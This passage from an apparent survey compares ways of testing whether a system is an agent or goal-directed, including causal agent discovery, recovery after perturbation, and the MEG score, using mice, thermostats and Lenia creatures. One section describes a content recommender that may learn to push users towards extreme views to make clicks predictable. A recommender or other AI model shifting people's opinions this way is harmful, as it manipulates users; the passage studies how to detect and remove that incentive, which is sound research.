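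Assumption 4 is more awkward. It ensures that the algorithms never misclassify another variable as a decision, but it comes close to stating that conclusion outright. The theorem also assumes that the system is a game whose agents have decisions and utilities. It guarantees that the experiments recover them, but it doesn't prove that anything with a terminal edge deserves to be called an agent.

Kenton and colleagues regard assumption 1 as the most restrictive and the others as more benign, but assumption 2 seems more restrictive than they suggest. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.55 and the mouse's chance of slipping is still 0.25. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.525 and going left with probability 0.475. The mouse would have to try each direction about 800 times for that difference to be twice its standard error. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, about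 ten tries in each direction would be enough. An animal that learned well by ordinary standards could therefore still respond less than optimally to some changes.

The assumption is even stronger if the agent has to respond as soon as it hears of a change, without trial and error. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with optimal policies for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of whatever influences its utility. The agent's policies and utility function are enough to reconstruct that model. The result holds for almost all tasks of the kind they consider. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

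A version of the mouse example without ice shows how the reconstruction works. The mouse chooses a side and gets the cheese if it is there. The cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.9, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter tells the mouse that in a fraction *α* of rounds the cheese will be put on the left, wherever it would otherwise have gone. An optimal mouse keeps choosing right as long as (1 − *α*) × 0.9 is more than one half, so it switches when *α* reaches 4/9. From that switching point, the experimenter can calculate the original probability as 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the whole proof as this trick repeated, and adds that the result does not show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

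The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its utility, so it doesn't apply to the mouse on ice. A mouse also doesn't need a causal model in advance if it can relearn the game after every change. Still, an agent that satisfied assumption 2 without relearning would be far more capable than most things people call agents.

The experimenter can detect a real decision even if the agent is not fully optimal, because one clear case in which the agent responds is enough. Even a clumsy learner should switch when the payoff reverses from 1 to 0. Kenton and colleagues therefore list weaker conditions for detecting a decision. The model must include the utility, or a variable on the causal path to it, and this must matter enough to affect the agent's behaviour. Some available intervention must change the best policy, and the agent must be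 able to respond to it. Under these conditions the algorithm finds the decision but may also report false ones.

Assumption 3 is harder to drop. When the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square in every round, left and right become equally good, and a real mouse may settle into either habit by accident. If it settled on left in one run and on right in another, after the cheese had moved, the experimenter would record a response where there should be none. Condition 2 would then fail, and the mouse would lose its only terminal edge. Any practical version of the test would need repeated runs and a statistical threshold, because the algorithm as written treats every difference as a response.

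*Reasoning about Causality in Games* describes each agent by a rule that lists the policies it might adopt in a given situation. The best response is only one such rule, and a modeller could use a cruder one. Theorem 1, however, relies on best responses.

Assumption 5 would also be hard to meet outside a simulation. Few experimenters can control exactly where the floor sends a mouse, and changing the consequences of a company's decisions would be harder still. Everitt does not see this as a serious problem. He wrote in the online discussion that the main value of the experiment is that someone could run it in principle, which helps people think clearly about agents.

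### An actor and a critic

The method's value as an aid to thinking is clearest in a system with more than one learning part, such as actor-critic reinforcement learning. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose an action. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic does better the closer that estimate is to the actual reward.

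Suppose the left of two levers brings an average reward of 0.2 and the right one 0.8. After training, the critic's estimates match these averages, and the actor pulls the right lever. The experimenter then swaps the wiring. If the critic's policy stays fixed, its estimates stay the same, and the actor still pulls the right lever because its own utility has not changed, so there is no arrow from the wiring to the actor's policy.

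If the experimenter instead lets the critic learn while fixing the actor's policy at trying each lever half the time, the critic's estimates become 0.8 and 0.2. So there is an arrow from the wiring to the critic's policy. This arrow is not terminal, because the critic would stop responding to the wiring if the reward no longer depended on it. When both parts are free to learn, the actor also switches to the left lever, but only because the critic's policy has changed.

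One terminal edge runs from the critic's estimate for the chosen action to the actor's policy, and the other runs from the critic's accuracy to the critic's policy. The two edges are not connected, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents.

This result corrects a plausible but mistaken model of the system, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised privately in 2019. In his model, only the critic is an agent, and the actor is part of its environment. A common way to analyse incentives is to check which variables lie on a path from an agent's decision to its utility. Neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path in Christiano's graph, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence them. But a system that learns which lever gives reward, and then pulls it, is clearly trying to influence them. Christiano offered the graph as a reason to doubt this kind of analysis.

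Algorithms 1 and 2 would have ruled out Christiano's graph because the actor's policy has an incoming terminal edge, but they do not provide a better analysis of incentives. The existing analysis was designed for a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues leave a version for several agents to future work. In a graph with fewer variables, the whole system appears as one agent, and the usual analysis gives the expected answer. The reader who objected to policies staying fixed within a round also thought that one agent was the better description, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice. The algorithms can't settle that disagreement because they begin after someone has chosen the variables.

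### A recommender with a hidden link

Even a game graph with the right agents can be misleading if it leaves out the arrows between mechanisms. For example, content recommenders may learn to push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and others proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their graph, the user's changed opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so the system appears to have no reason to change those opinions.

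Whether that is true depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past data about users, it reflects how people reacted to earlier recommendations. A change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would then change the data, the predicted clicks and eventually the recommender's policy. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the sign of an attempt to influence people. They conclude that incentive analysis based on game graphs is trustworthy only when no mechanism except a decision's policy responds to another mechanism.

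### Agents that share a goal

Assumption 1 fails whenever two agents have the same utility. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of an assistance game, in which a person knows what they want and a robot has to infer it from the person's behaviour. Each makes two decisions, and both aim to satisfy the person's preferences. Algorithm 1 finds the right edges, including a terminal edge from the shared utility to each of the four policies. But Algorithm 2 groups decisions by their terminal edges, so it assigns all four decisions to one agent.

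Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish one agent from two. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own policies never form a loop. In the assistance game, the best way for the person to signal a preference depends on how the robot interprets signals, and the best interpretation depends on how the person signals, so the arrows form a loop. A single agent that remembered its own preferences would not need to signal them to itself, so the loop is a reason to treat the person and the robot as two agents.

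The condition would probably not separate the members of every team. Suppose two chess players take alternate turns on the same side, and both see the whole board and remember every move. They have nothing to signal to each other, so the arrows among their policies would not form a loop, and the algorithm would still count them as one player.

Assumption 1 also fails when an agent's decision affects its utility only through its reputation. For example, a restaurant's customers might pay before they eat, so that the quality of the food on a given evening affects their enjoyment but not that evening's takings. But customers choose a restaurant by what they know of its usual standard, so a policy of cooking well brings in money. When the experimenter changes what a visit is worth to the restaurant, the leave-one-out procedure keeps the customers' policy fixed. Better cooking then cannot attract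 more customers, so the restaurant has no reason to change its cooking, and Algorithm 2 labels food quality a chance variable.

If the restaurant replaces its cook without announcing it, the staff can adapt to the change but the customers can't. Earlier work on causal games covered only interventions known to all the agents or to none of them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some of the agents can see before they choose a policy.

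## How do other measures turn goal-directedness into a matter of degree?

The causal definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents, so a mouse that heads for the cheese eight times out of ten can get the same label as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues consider this a weakness and want a continuous score. Perturbation measures aim to provide one, based either on recovery after a push or on how well a goal predicts behaviour.

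### Recovery after a push

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff gave an early account of the recovery approach in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He looked for a match between what a system does and what is happening around it, and called the match directive correlation. For example, the mouse without ice sees where the cheese is before moving. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide where the cheese goes, the toss affects the cheese's location and, through what the mouse sees, the mouse's direction. Location and direction jointly determine whether the mouse eats, which it does only if they match. Since they match whichever way the coin falls, the mouse's direction is directively correlated with the cheese's location.

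For Sommerhoff, the degree of correlation depends on the range of circumstances over which the match holds. If an experimenter can hide cheese in any of eight places in a maze, and the mouse goes to the correct place for six of them, the range is six places.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains two looser signs of goal-directedness that the philosopher Ernest Nagel relied on. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens the goal. For example, the blood of mammals stays at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both change their rates when the animal drinks or sweats. An experimenter could test plasticity by varying the starting concentration, and persistence by disturbing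 the concentration while the body is correcting it. Nagel's signs aren't numerical measures, but since persistence holds only within limits, an experimenter could record how large a disturbance the body can absorb.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint applies his test to the whole physical process, without separating a system from its surroundings. He calls the starting points that lead to the target configurations the basin of attraction. A satellite fails the test because it has no tendency to return to its orbit after a nudge.

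One program that passes the test calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope of (*x*² − 2)², which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). From a guess of 1, the first step gives 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the estimate keeps falling until it reaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer after such interference.

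Flint proposes three dimensions for describing these systems. Robustness is how many ways, and how far, the system can be perturbed and still head for the target. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a new target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no similarly small change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. The essay doesn't combine the three dimensions into a score.

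One obvious score is the share of perturbations from which the system recovers, but this share depends heavily on which perturbations the experimenter tries. In the square-root program as Flint prints it, an estimate of −1 converges to −1.414. An estimate beyond about 22.4 in either direction makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so the estimate grows without limit. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint states, since he includes every number that the computer can represent. If an experimenter overwrites the estimate with random numbers between 0 and 10, the program recovers practically every time. With random numbers between −10 and 10, it recovers only half the time, unless the experimenter also accepts −1.414 as a target.

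In dynamical systems theory, the standard term for the target set is "attractor", meaning a set of states that a system approaches and then stays in. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. Such a state lasts only while energy flows through the system, as a candle flame lasts only while there is wax. He argues that this explains the older signs of goal-directedness, including plasticity, persistence and negative feedback, without appealing to conscious intention or to causes that work backwards in time. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, take his account to make goal-directedness a matter of degree, so that a system is more goal-directed the better it stays inside its basin of attraction when perturbed.

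### Blinding a pattern to part of its world

A complicated system has far too many states for anyone to map its whole basin, so Cool and colleagues mapped part of a basin, using a single kind of perturbation in a simulated world called Lenia. Lenia is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed growth rule raises or lowers each cell's value according to a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Some starting arrangements settle into compact patterns that keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Researchers call these patterns creatures, although the program contains only cells and the rule for updating them.

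As the perturbation, Cool and colleagues made regions of the grid invisible. Cells near such a region averaged over only the rest of their neighbourhood. In the first experiment, they placed four creatures in ten environments with differently shaped invisible regions. Each creature ran for 2,000 steps from the centre in each of 360 starting directions.

Three of the four creatures tended to avoid the invisible regions. The most successful, the Orbium, travelled straight until its cells' neighbourhoods began to overlap a region, then turned away more strongly as it got closer. Another often slid along the edges. A third sometimes collapsed into a different shape and re-emerged travelling the opposite way. The fourth, S1s, usually broke down on contact. The researchers called the avoidance "agnosiophobia", meaning fear of the unknown, but found no mechanism in Lenia designed to produce it.

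In the second experiment, they put a permanent, invisible patch of three by three cells over each active cell of a creature in turn. To decide whether the creature had recovered, they sorted its active cells by value and compared the list with a typical one for that creature. They counted it as recovered once the average difference over five consecutive steps was within the range seen in undisturbed creatures. If the total activity dropped below 0.01, they counted the creature as dead. Patterns that spread chaotically across the grid or turned into something else counted as not recovered.

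Sorting the values discards their positions, so in principle a scrambled creature could pass. Cool and colleagues accept that different patterns can give the same sorted list, but report that the measure reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

A patch on either side of a creature made it turn away from that side. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the creature's shape became badly distorted, and the spots that caused large turns lay next to spots where a patch was fatal. In the Orbium, the spots that caused turning lay ahead of the fatal ones, so an invisible region usually turned the creature before reaching a fatal spot. S1s had fatal spots along most of its front and rarely got the chance to turn.

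The creatures recovered their shape but not their heading, which allowed them to escape. The score therefore depends on which target the experimenter chooses. An Orbium that turns round and travels away intact has recovered completely if the target is its shape, but has failed if the target is its original course.

Cool and colleagues tested one kind of perturbation at one scale. They suggest that the geometry of a basin might one day yield a general measure of goal-directedness, but they don't claim to have found one.

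### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is a problem for all these accounts. Its behaviour is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns after a nudge. Many physical systems that settle into a steady state meet both criteria, although hardly anyone would say that they have goals. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. *Defining optimization* raises a similar difficulty. Most definitions count any path that starts in a basin of attraction as optimisation, whereas people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

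Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent, except where the system itself brings them into balance. His example of such a system is the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms regulate the engine's speed. If someone disconnects the governor, its arms can take any position at any engine speed. No law of nature links the arms' position to the engine's speed, so their balance must come from how the machine is built.

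Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on how its system is built. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble stops returning to the bottom. Turning the bowl over would show the same dependence and leave the marble and the bowl intact.

Bedau finds similar counterexamples to simpler versions of Nagel's condition. A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature has two independent variables. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two independent restoring forces. Neither addition makes the pendulum more goal-directed. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

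Flint accepts that the ball in the valley is an optimising system, but a weak one. The ball still reaches the bottom after a change in its position or speed, but not if a barrier blocks it or it becomes a cube. If we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. The system then has the same target but withstands more kinds of interference. James's iron filings and Romeo would fall at different points on this scale of robustness.

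This reply is consistent, but it implies that nearly everything that settles into a steady state is slightly goal-directed. Nagel thought such a broad concept would be superfluous. Bedau adds that faulty systems would count as having the wrong goals. Suppose a thermostat jams with the heater on and the room settles at 35 °C. After someone opens and closes a window, the room returns to 35 °C, so under a recovery test that temperature would count as the goal.

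Heylighen responds by admitting only attractors that are far from equilibrium, which excludes the ball at the bottom of the bowl because it needs no energy to stay there. Cool and colleagues object that this rule also excludes their Lenia creatures, which have no energy variable. They would prefer to rank the ball, the creatures and living things on a single scale, based on the structure of their attractors.

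Someone who doubts that a pattern on a grid has goals would not mind that Heylighen's energy condition excludes it. A more serious problem is that the condition admits flames and hurricanes. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that recovery is too permissive a criterion, because flames and hurricanes also show stable or recurrent behaviour. Adding the energy condition doesn't exclude them, since both need a constant supply of energy.

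One can also keep recovery as a sign of goal-directedness but require something more for agency. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, agency begins when an organism adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. They also distinguish a thermostat, whose standard of success is set by a designer or user, from an organism, whose standard comes from the processes that keep it alive. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise treat goals as temporary attractors within a network of means and ends that ultimately serves the organism's self-maintenance.

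Testing these added conditions would require different experiments. For instance, an experimenter could test for anticipation by warning an animal before each disturbance and seeing whether it acts before the disturbance arrives. Recovery measures are easier to justify when the goal is already known and the question is how robustly a system pursues it.

### Does the perturbation get through?

Perturbations can also show how strongly a system and its surroundings affect each other. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* describes an experiment on a ring of 210 cells, each either 0 or 1. Ten neighbouring cells form the system, and the other 200 are its environment. Both parts have their own rule for updating a cell from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The experimenter flips one cell and compares the next 32 steps with an undisturbed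 run. This gives three quantities between 0 and 1:

- *X*, the share of environment cells that differ after a flip inside the system
- *Y*, the share of system cells that differ after a flip in the environment
- *S*, the share of system cells that still differ in the second half of the run after a flip inside the system, while the experimenter holds the environment to its undisturbed course.

The shares include only cells the flip has had time to reach and are averaged over all the steps counted. Two further scores combine the shares. Coupling is *S*(*X* + *Y*), and directional influence is *S*(*X* − *Y*), which is positive when the system affects its environment more than the environment affects it.

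Of 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of rules, 1,625 had positive coupling. The median was only 0.0039, on a scale that goes up to 2. Outward influence was stronger in 725 pairs and inward influence in 900. Outward influence isn't a sign of agency, because the maximum coupling of 2 requires *X* and *Y* both to be 1, which makes directional influence zero. High coupling isn't a sign of agency either. When both parts of the ring followed a simple additive rule, with no task to perform, coupling was 0.1226, about 30 times the median.

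The profile even penalises self-repair. A system that quickly undoes the effect of a flipped cell has low *S* and low coupling. A recovery measure would give the same behaviour a high score.

The paper's stronger result concerns a separate task in which success has a definition of its own. A fair coin sets a challenge. A sensor registers it, an internal channel passes the signal on, and an actuator produces a response, which has to match the challenge. If the response is wrong with probability *ε*, and *ε* is below one half, then each of the three links must carry at least

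1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

bits of information. With an error rate of 21.2 per cent, this is about 0.25 bits. The result holds only if the challenge is unpredictable, no single response works for every challenge, and the challenge can't affect the result by another route.

Information is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of regulation. The paper compares two controllers whose sensor, internal channel and actuator make errors 10, 5 and 10 per cent of the time. One is set up to match the challenge, and the other to do the opposite. Both have a coupling of 0.758, calculated here from the information each link carries. Over 100,000 trials, the first succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent. The electrician's rewiring of the heater likewise reversed the result without interrupting any signal. A profile of this kind can rule out successful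 regulation but can't confirm it.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues drew on Dennett's intentional stance to calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than a device. MacDermott and colleagues instead proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer's predictions become when the observer assumes the system has a goal.

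A utility function alone predicts only what a perfect agent would do, and real systems make mistakes. MEG therefore compares the system with a range of model policies, one for each achievable level of expected utility. Each model is the most random policy that achieves exactly that level, so it assumes a level of performance and as little else as possible.

For a single decision, the model gives an action *d* in situation *s* the probability

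*P*(*d* | *s*, *β*) = e^(*β* × *U*(*d*, *s*)) / (sum of e^(*β* × *U*(*d′*, *s*)) over all available actions *d′*).

Here *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of the action, and *β* sets how much more likely better actions are than worse ones. All actions are equally likely when *β* is zero, and the best action becomes almost certain as *β* increases. In a sequence of decisions, the calculation must also include what each action makes possible later.

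MEG uses whichever *β* predicts the system best, and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess:

MEG = maximum over *β* of the average of [ln *P*(*d* | *s*, *β*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of available actions and the average runs over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose the mouse that can see the cheese approaches it 80 per cent of the time, and its utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model's odds of approaching are e^*β* to e^(−*β*), or e^(2*β*) to 1. The model predicts best when these match the mouse's actual odds of 4 to 1, so *β* is ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's behaviour is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always approaches the cheese, the model can predict it perfectly. The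 average log-probability is then zero, and MEG reaches 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

| How often the mouse approaches the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After 20 rounds with the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the evidence would typically favour the goal-directed policy by a factor of about 47. For the mouse that never misses, the factor would be about a million. Longer tasks provide more evidence and so allow higher scores, which makes scores from tasks of different lengths hard to compare.

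The scale of the utility function doesn't affect MEG, because doubling every utility halves the best *β*. If the system can't affect the utility, MEG is zero. For example, when the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square in every round, every policy earns the same amount of cheese, and the only model left is the random one. MEG gives the same score to a mouse that avoids the cheese as to one that seeks it just as reliably, and it can score a means at least as highly as the end it serves.

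When the system's goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score of any utility function in a chosen set. A neural network can represent this set, and an algorithm can search it by adjusting the network's parameters in small steps. The search may not find the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on MEG.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each move, there is a 0.3 probability that wind pushes the system one extra square up. The system gains 10 points for reaching the goal square, loses 10 for a cliff square, and loses 1 for any other square. The known-utility score uses these points as the utility function, while the unknown-utility score uses the best function found with a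 neural network.

The first experiment mixed random actions into an otherwise optimal policy. These are some of the scores:

| Chance of a random action | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as behaviour becomes more random, which is what a measure of goal-directedness should do. The known-utility score rises slightly at the end, but too little to matter.

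The gap between the columns is more surprising, because with only 10 per cent random actions, the real utility function already predicts the system much less well than the one the network found. This is probably because mistakes that lose many points are rarer in MEG's models than mistakes that lose few, while this policy makes both equally often. A random step over the cliff is very unlikely under the real utility function, but less so under one with milder penalties. If so, the low score partly reflects the kind of mistakes the system makes, not just how often it makes them.

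In the second experiment, the policies were optimal but the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues write that the known-utility score decreased as the task became easier. Their explanation is that more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. This fits the overall trend, in which the score halved, but not the last step, in which it rose from 16.8 to 18.9 as the goal region grew from three squares to four. Chance in the calculation can't explain the rise, because the known-utility score is deterministic. A larger goal region also changes the optimal policy, and therefore the behaviour that MEG scores, which may partly explain the rise.

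The unknown-utility score stayed roughly level because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour well, however many other squares were also goals.

With one goal square, the unknown-utility score was lower than the known-utility score. That shouldn't happen if the network can represent the real utility function, because the highest score in a set can't be lower than any other score in it. The search had evidently missed a better function, even on a grid of 40 squares.

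### One set of circumstances

MEG as published doesn't require perturbing the system or changing how its actions work. The observer does have to be able to run the model policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough. The score describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores, for instance if their first actions lead them into different parts of the environment.

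Scoring behavior in only one set of situations can also make an accidental goal look real. Suppose the cheese has always been on the right. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that always turns right because of the way it walks both get the cheese every time, and both score 0.69 for seeking cheese. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left in half the rounds, the mouse that seeks cheese still scores 0.69. The mouse that always turns right gets the cheese only half the time, so the random model predicts its behavior best and it scores zero.

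MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions like this one might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. Anyone extending the measure this way would have to specify how long the system has to adapt. For example, a third mouse might have learned to run to the right without looking, because looking had never been necessary. It would score zero immediately after the change, but it might score 0.69 once it had learned to look.

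## On which systems do the tests agree, and on which do they differ?

Of the six systems in the table below, a rock stuck in a pipe and a mouse that chooses its direction at random fail every test. The tests disagree on each of the other four. The mice are on the three icy squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and they can't see it before they move. The thermostat is considered without its designers. The MEG scores are for a single choice between two options, so the maximum is 0.69.

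| System | Disturbance test | Causal definition | Recovery | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | Controls nothing | Not an agent* | Does not recover | 0 |
| Ball in a bowl | Controls nothing* | Not an agent | Recovers, weakly* | 0 |
| Thermostat | Controls temperature* | Not an agent* | Recovers | 0.69 |
| Mouse that always goes right | Controls nothing | Not an agent | Does not recover | 0.69 |
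| Mouse that relearns | Controls nothing | Agent* | Recovers, given time | 0.69 |
| Mouse that chooses at random | Controls nothing | Not an agent | Does not recover | 0* |

An asterisk marks a verdict that researchers who proposed or use the test have stated. The other verdicts come from working through each procedure.

### The rock and the ball

The rock would pass a carelessly run disturbance test, because the flow past it stays at zero when the water pressure behind it rises. But the rock uses no source of energy and has no output that an experimenter could block, so Kennaway's definition of a control system excludes it, as it excludes the nail. Whether the rock returns to its place depends on how the experimenter moves it. If someone lifts it out of the pipe, it stays out, as the table records. If they drop it a little way upstream, the current may carry it back, and the rock and the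 stream together behave like the ball in the bowl.

MEG is zero because the rock has only one available action, so assuming a goal can't improve the prediction. An observer could get a different result by treating the rock's size as a decision with three options: too small, exactly right and too big to enter the pipe. Only the exact fit stops the water, so the rock would score ln 3, or about 1.1, the maximum for three options. MEG shares this weakness with the earlier measure by Orseau and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues criticise for it. Because that earlier measure is based only on what a system actually does, it may classify a rock that blocks a pipe by accident as an agent.

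The ball differs from the thermostat in how it responds to a lasting push. If a steady sideways force equal to a tenth of the ball's weight acts on it in a round bowl with a radius of 20 cm, the ball moves about 2 cm from the centre and stays there until the force stops. The thermostat in the worked example brings the room back to 20 °C while the window is still open. A test that measures recovery only after the push ends would not detect this difference.

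However, a lasting push does not distinguish every controller from every ball in a bowl. A control loop whose output is proportional to the error also leaves some error uncorrected, and a steeper bowl holds the ball closer to the centre. Kennaway likens a nailed-down object to a ball in a bowl with a much stronger restoring force. Unlike a controller, the ball has no powered output that an experimenter could hold constant while leaving the ball free to move.

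The algorithm for the causal definition finds no agent because there are no arrows between mechanisms. The shape of the bowl and the strength of gravity don't respond to each other or to anything else in the system. The MEG score again depends on what counts as a choice. If an observer treats rolling left or right as the decision and the ball's starting side as the observation, the ball always takes the direction that leads to the bottom. It then scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that sees the cheese and always goes to it.

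### Three mice on the ice

The three mice fail the disturbance test for the same reason. The obvious candidate for a controlled variable is the average amount of cheese per round, which is 0.7 pieces for a mouse that goes right. An experimenter can disturb it by handing out an extra piece every tenth round, whatever the mouse does, which raises the average to 0.8 without changing the advantage of going right. A mouse that controlled the average at 0.7 would now go left in a quarter of the rounds to restore it. The mouse that relearns wants as much cheese as possible, so it keeps going right and the average stays at 0.8. A real mouse eventually gets full, so a disturbance test on one might well find a reference level for food.

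Moving the cheese makes the relearning mouse look more like a controller. When the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the average falls to 0.3, then returns to 0.7 as the mouse learns to go left, so the mouse passes the recovery test if the experimenter waits. But if the cheese is always on the right, the average rises to 0.75 and stays there, because the mouse's learning counteracts drops in the average but not rises.

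After the cheese moves, the success rate of the mouse that always goes right stays at 0.3, and its policy responds to neither the cheese nor the ice. It still gets the maximum MEG score, 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any uniquely optimal policy gets the maximum, and going right is uniquely optimal while the cheese is usually on the right. The mouse still misses the cheese in three out of ten of those rounds, but this doesn't lower its score because MEG measures how predictable its choices are, not how often they succeed.

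When the cheese moves to the left, the score of the mouse that always goes right stays at 0.69, because going right is now uniquely the worst policy and MEG scores the worst policy as highly as the best. The relearning mouse switches to the left and also scores 0.69, so even comparing scores before and after the change doesn't distinguish the two mice. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that MEG could be adjusted to give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice. The mouse that always goes right would then score −0.69, and the adjusted MEG would agree with the causal definition about both mice.

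The mouse that chooses at random gets the cheese half the time, wherever the cheese usually is and however slippery the floor, so its success rate would stay steady if an experimenter changed only the ice and the cheese's usual location. The disturbance test avoids a false positive here because it compares the result with the expected effect of the changes. A random choice is expected to succeed half the time in all these conditions, so nothing is opposing the changes.

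A mouse can also choose at random because the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. All policies then do equally well, so MEG is zero even for the mouse that relearns. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right nine times out of ten, the mouse that relearns will start going right and the other won't. The causal definition classifies the two mice differently even before this change, because it depends on how each would respond.

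### What happens when someone rewires the heater

The thermostat passes three of the tests and fails the causal definition. In the equation *q* = *b* × *o* + *d*, opening a window changes *d*, and rewiring the heater changes *b*, the warming per unit of output. The thermostat's rule for adjusting the heater stays the same in both cases.

Suppose the room starts 5 degrees too cold, *κ* is still 1 per minute and the heater has 10 units of output in reserve. Until the heater reaches its limit, the error is 5e^(−*bκt*), which gives these values in degrees:

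| Minutes | Normal heater (*b* = 1) | Half as effective (*b* = 0.5) | Reversed (*b* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 15 |

When *b* is halved, the heater needs twice as much extra output and takes twice as long, but the unchanged rule still removes the error. When *b* is reversed, the same rule turns the heater up because the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The heater reaches its limit after about 1.1 minutes, and the room stays at 5 °C. If *b* were zero, the output would also climb to its limit but would not affect the temperature.

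A very effective heater can also make the loop unstable. Kennaway's limit on the speed of a loop with a delay applies here to *b* × *κ*, because the two numbers affect the error only through their product. If heat takes half a minute to reach the thermometer, a heater four times as effective as normal would make the temperature swing further and further from the reference. So the thermostat's fixed rule can still control the temperature after many changes in the heater's effect, but only if more output still warms the room and the warming isn't too strong for the delay.

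The thermostat would need a different rule to handle the reversal. An engineer could add a device that reverses the heater's adjustments whenever the error has grown for a full minute. With the heater reversed, the error would reach 13.6 degrees in the first minute and then fall to 0.7 degrees over the next three. The device would be crude, since a sudden cold spell could also trigger it, but the thermostat would now change its rule when its actions had a different effect.

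Whether the improved thermostat adapts is open to dispute, because the old rule and the new device together form a larger fixed rule. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes this point about reinforcement learning. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the mapping from inputs to outputs has to change. The causal definition requires a change in the mapping, so an ordinary thermostat and most fixed-weight policies fail it.

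### The control theorist's answer

A control theorist can accept everything in the table of errors and still say that the thermostat controls the temperature. Kennaway gives the room thermostat and a car's cruise control as everyday examples of control systems. If a mechanic connected the throttle backwards, the cruise control would no longer hold the car's speed, but this wouldn't change the fact that it had held the speed on every hill the day before.

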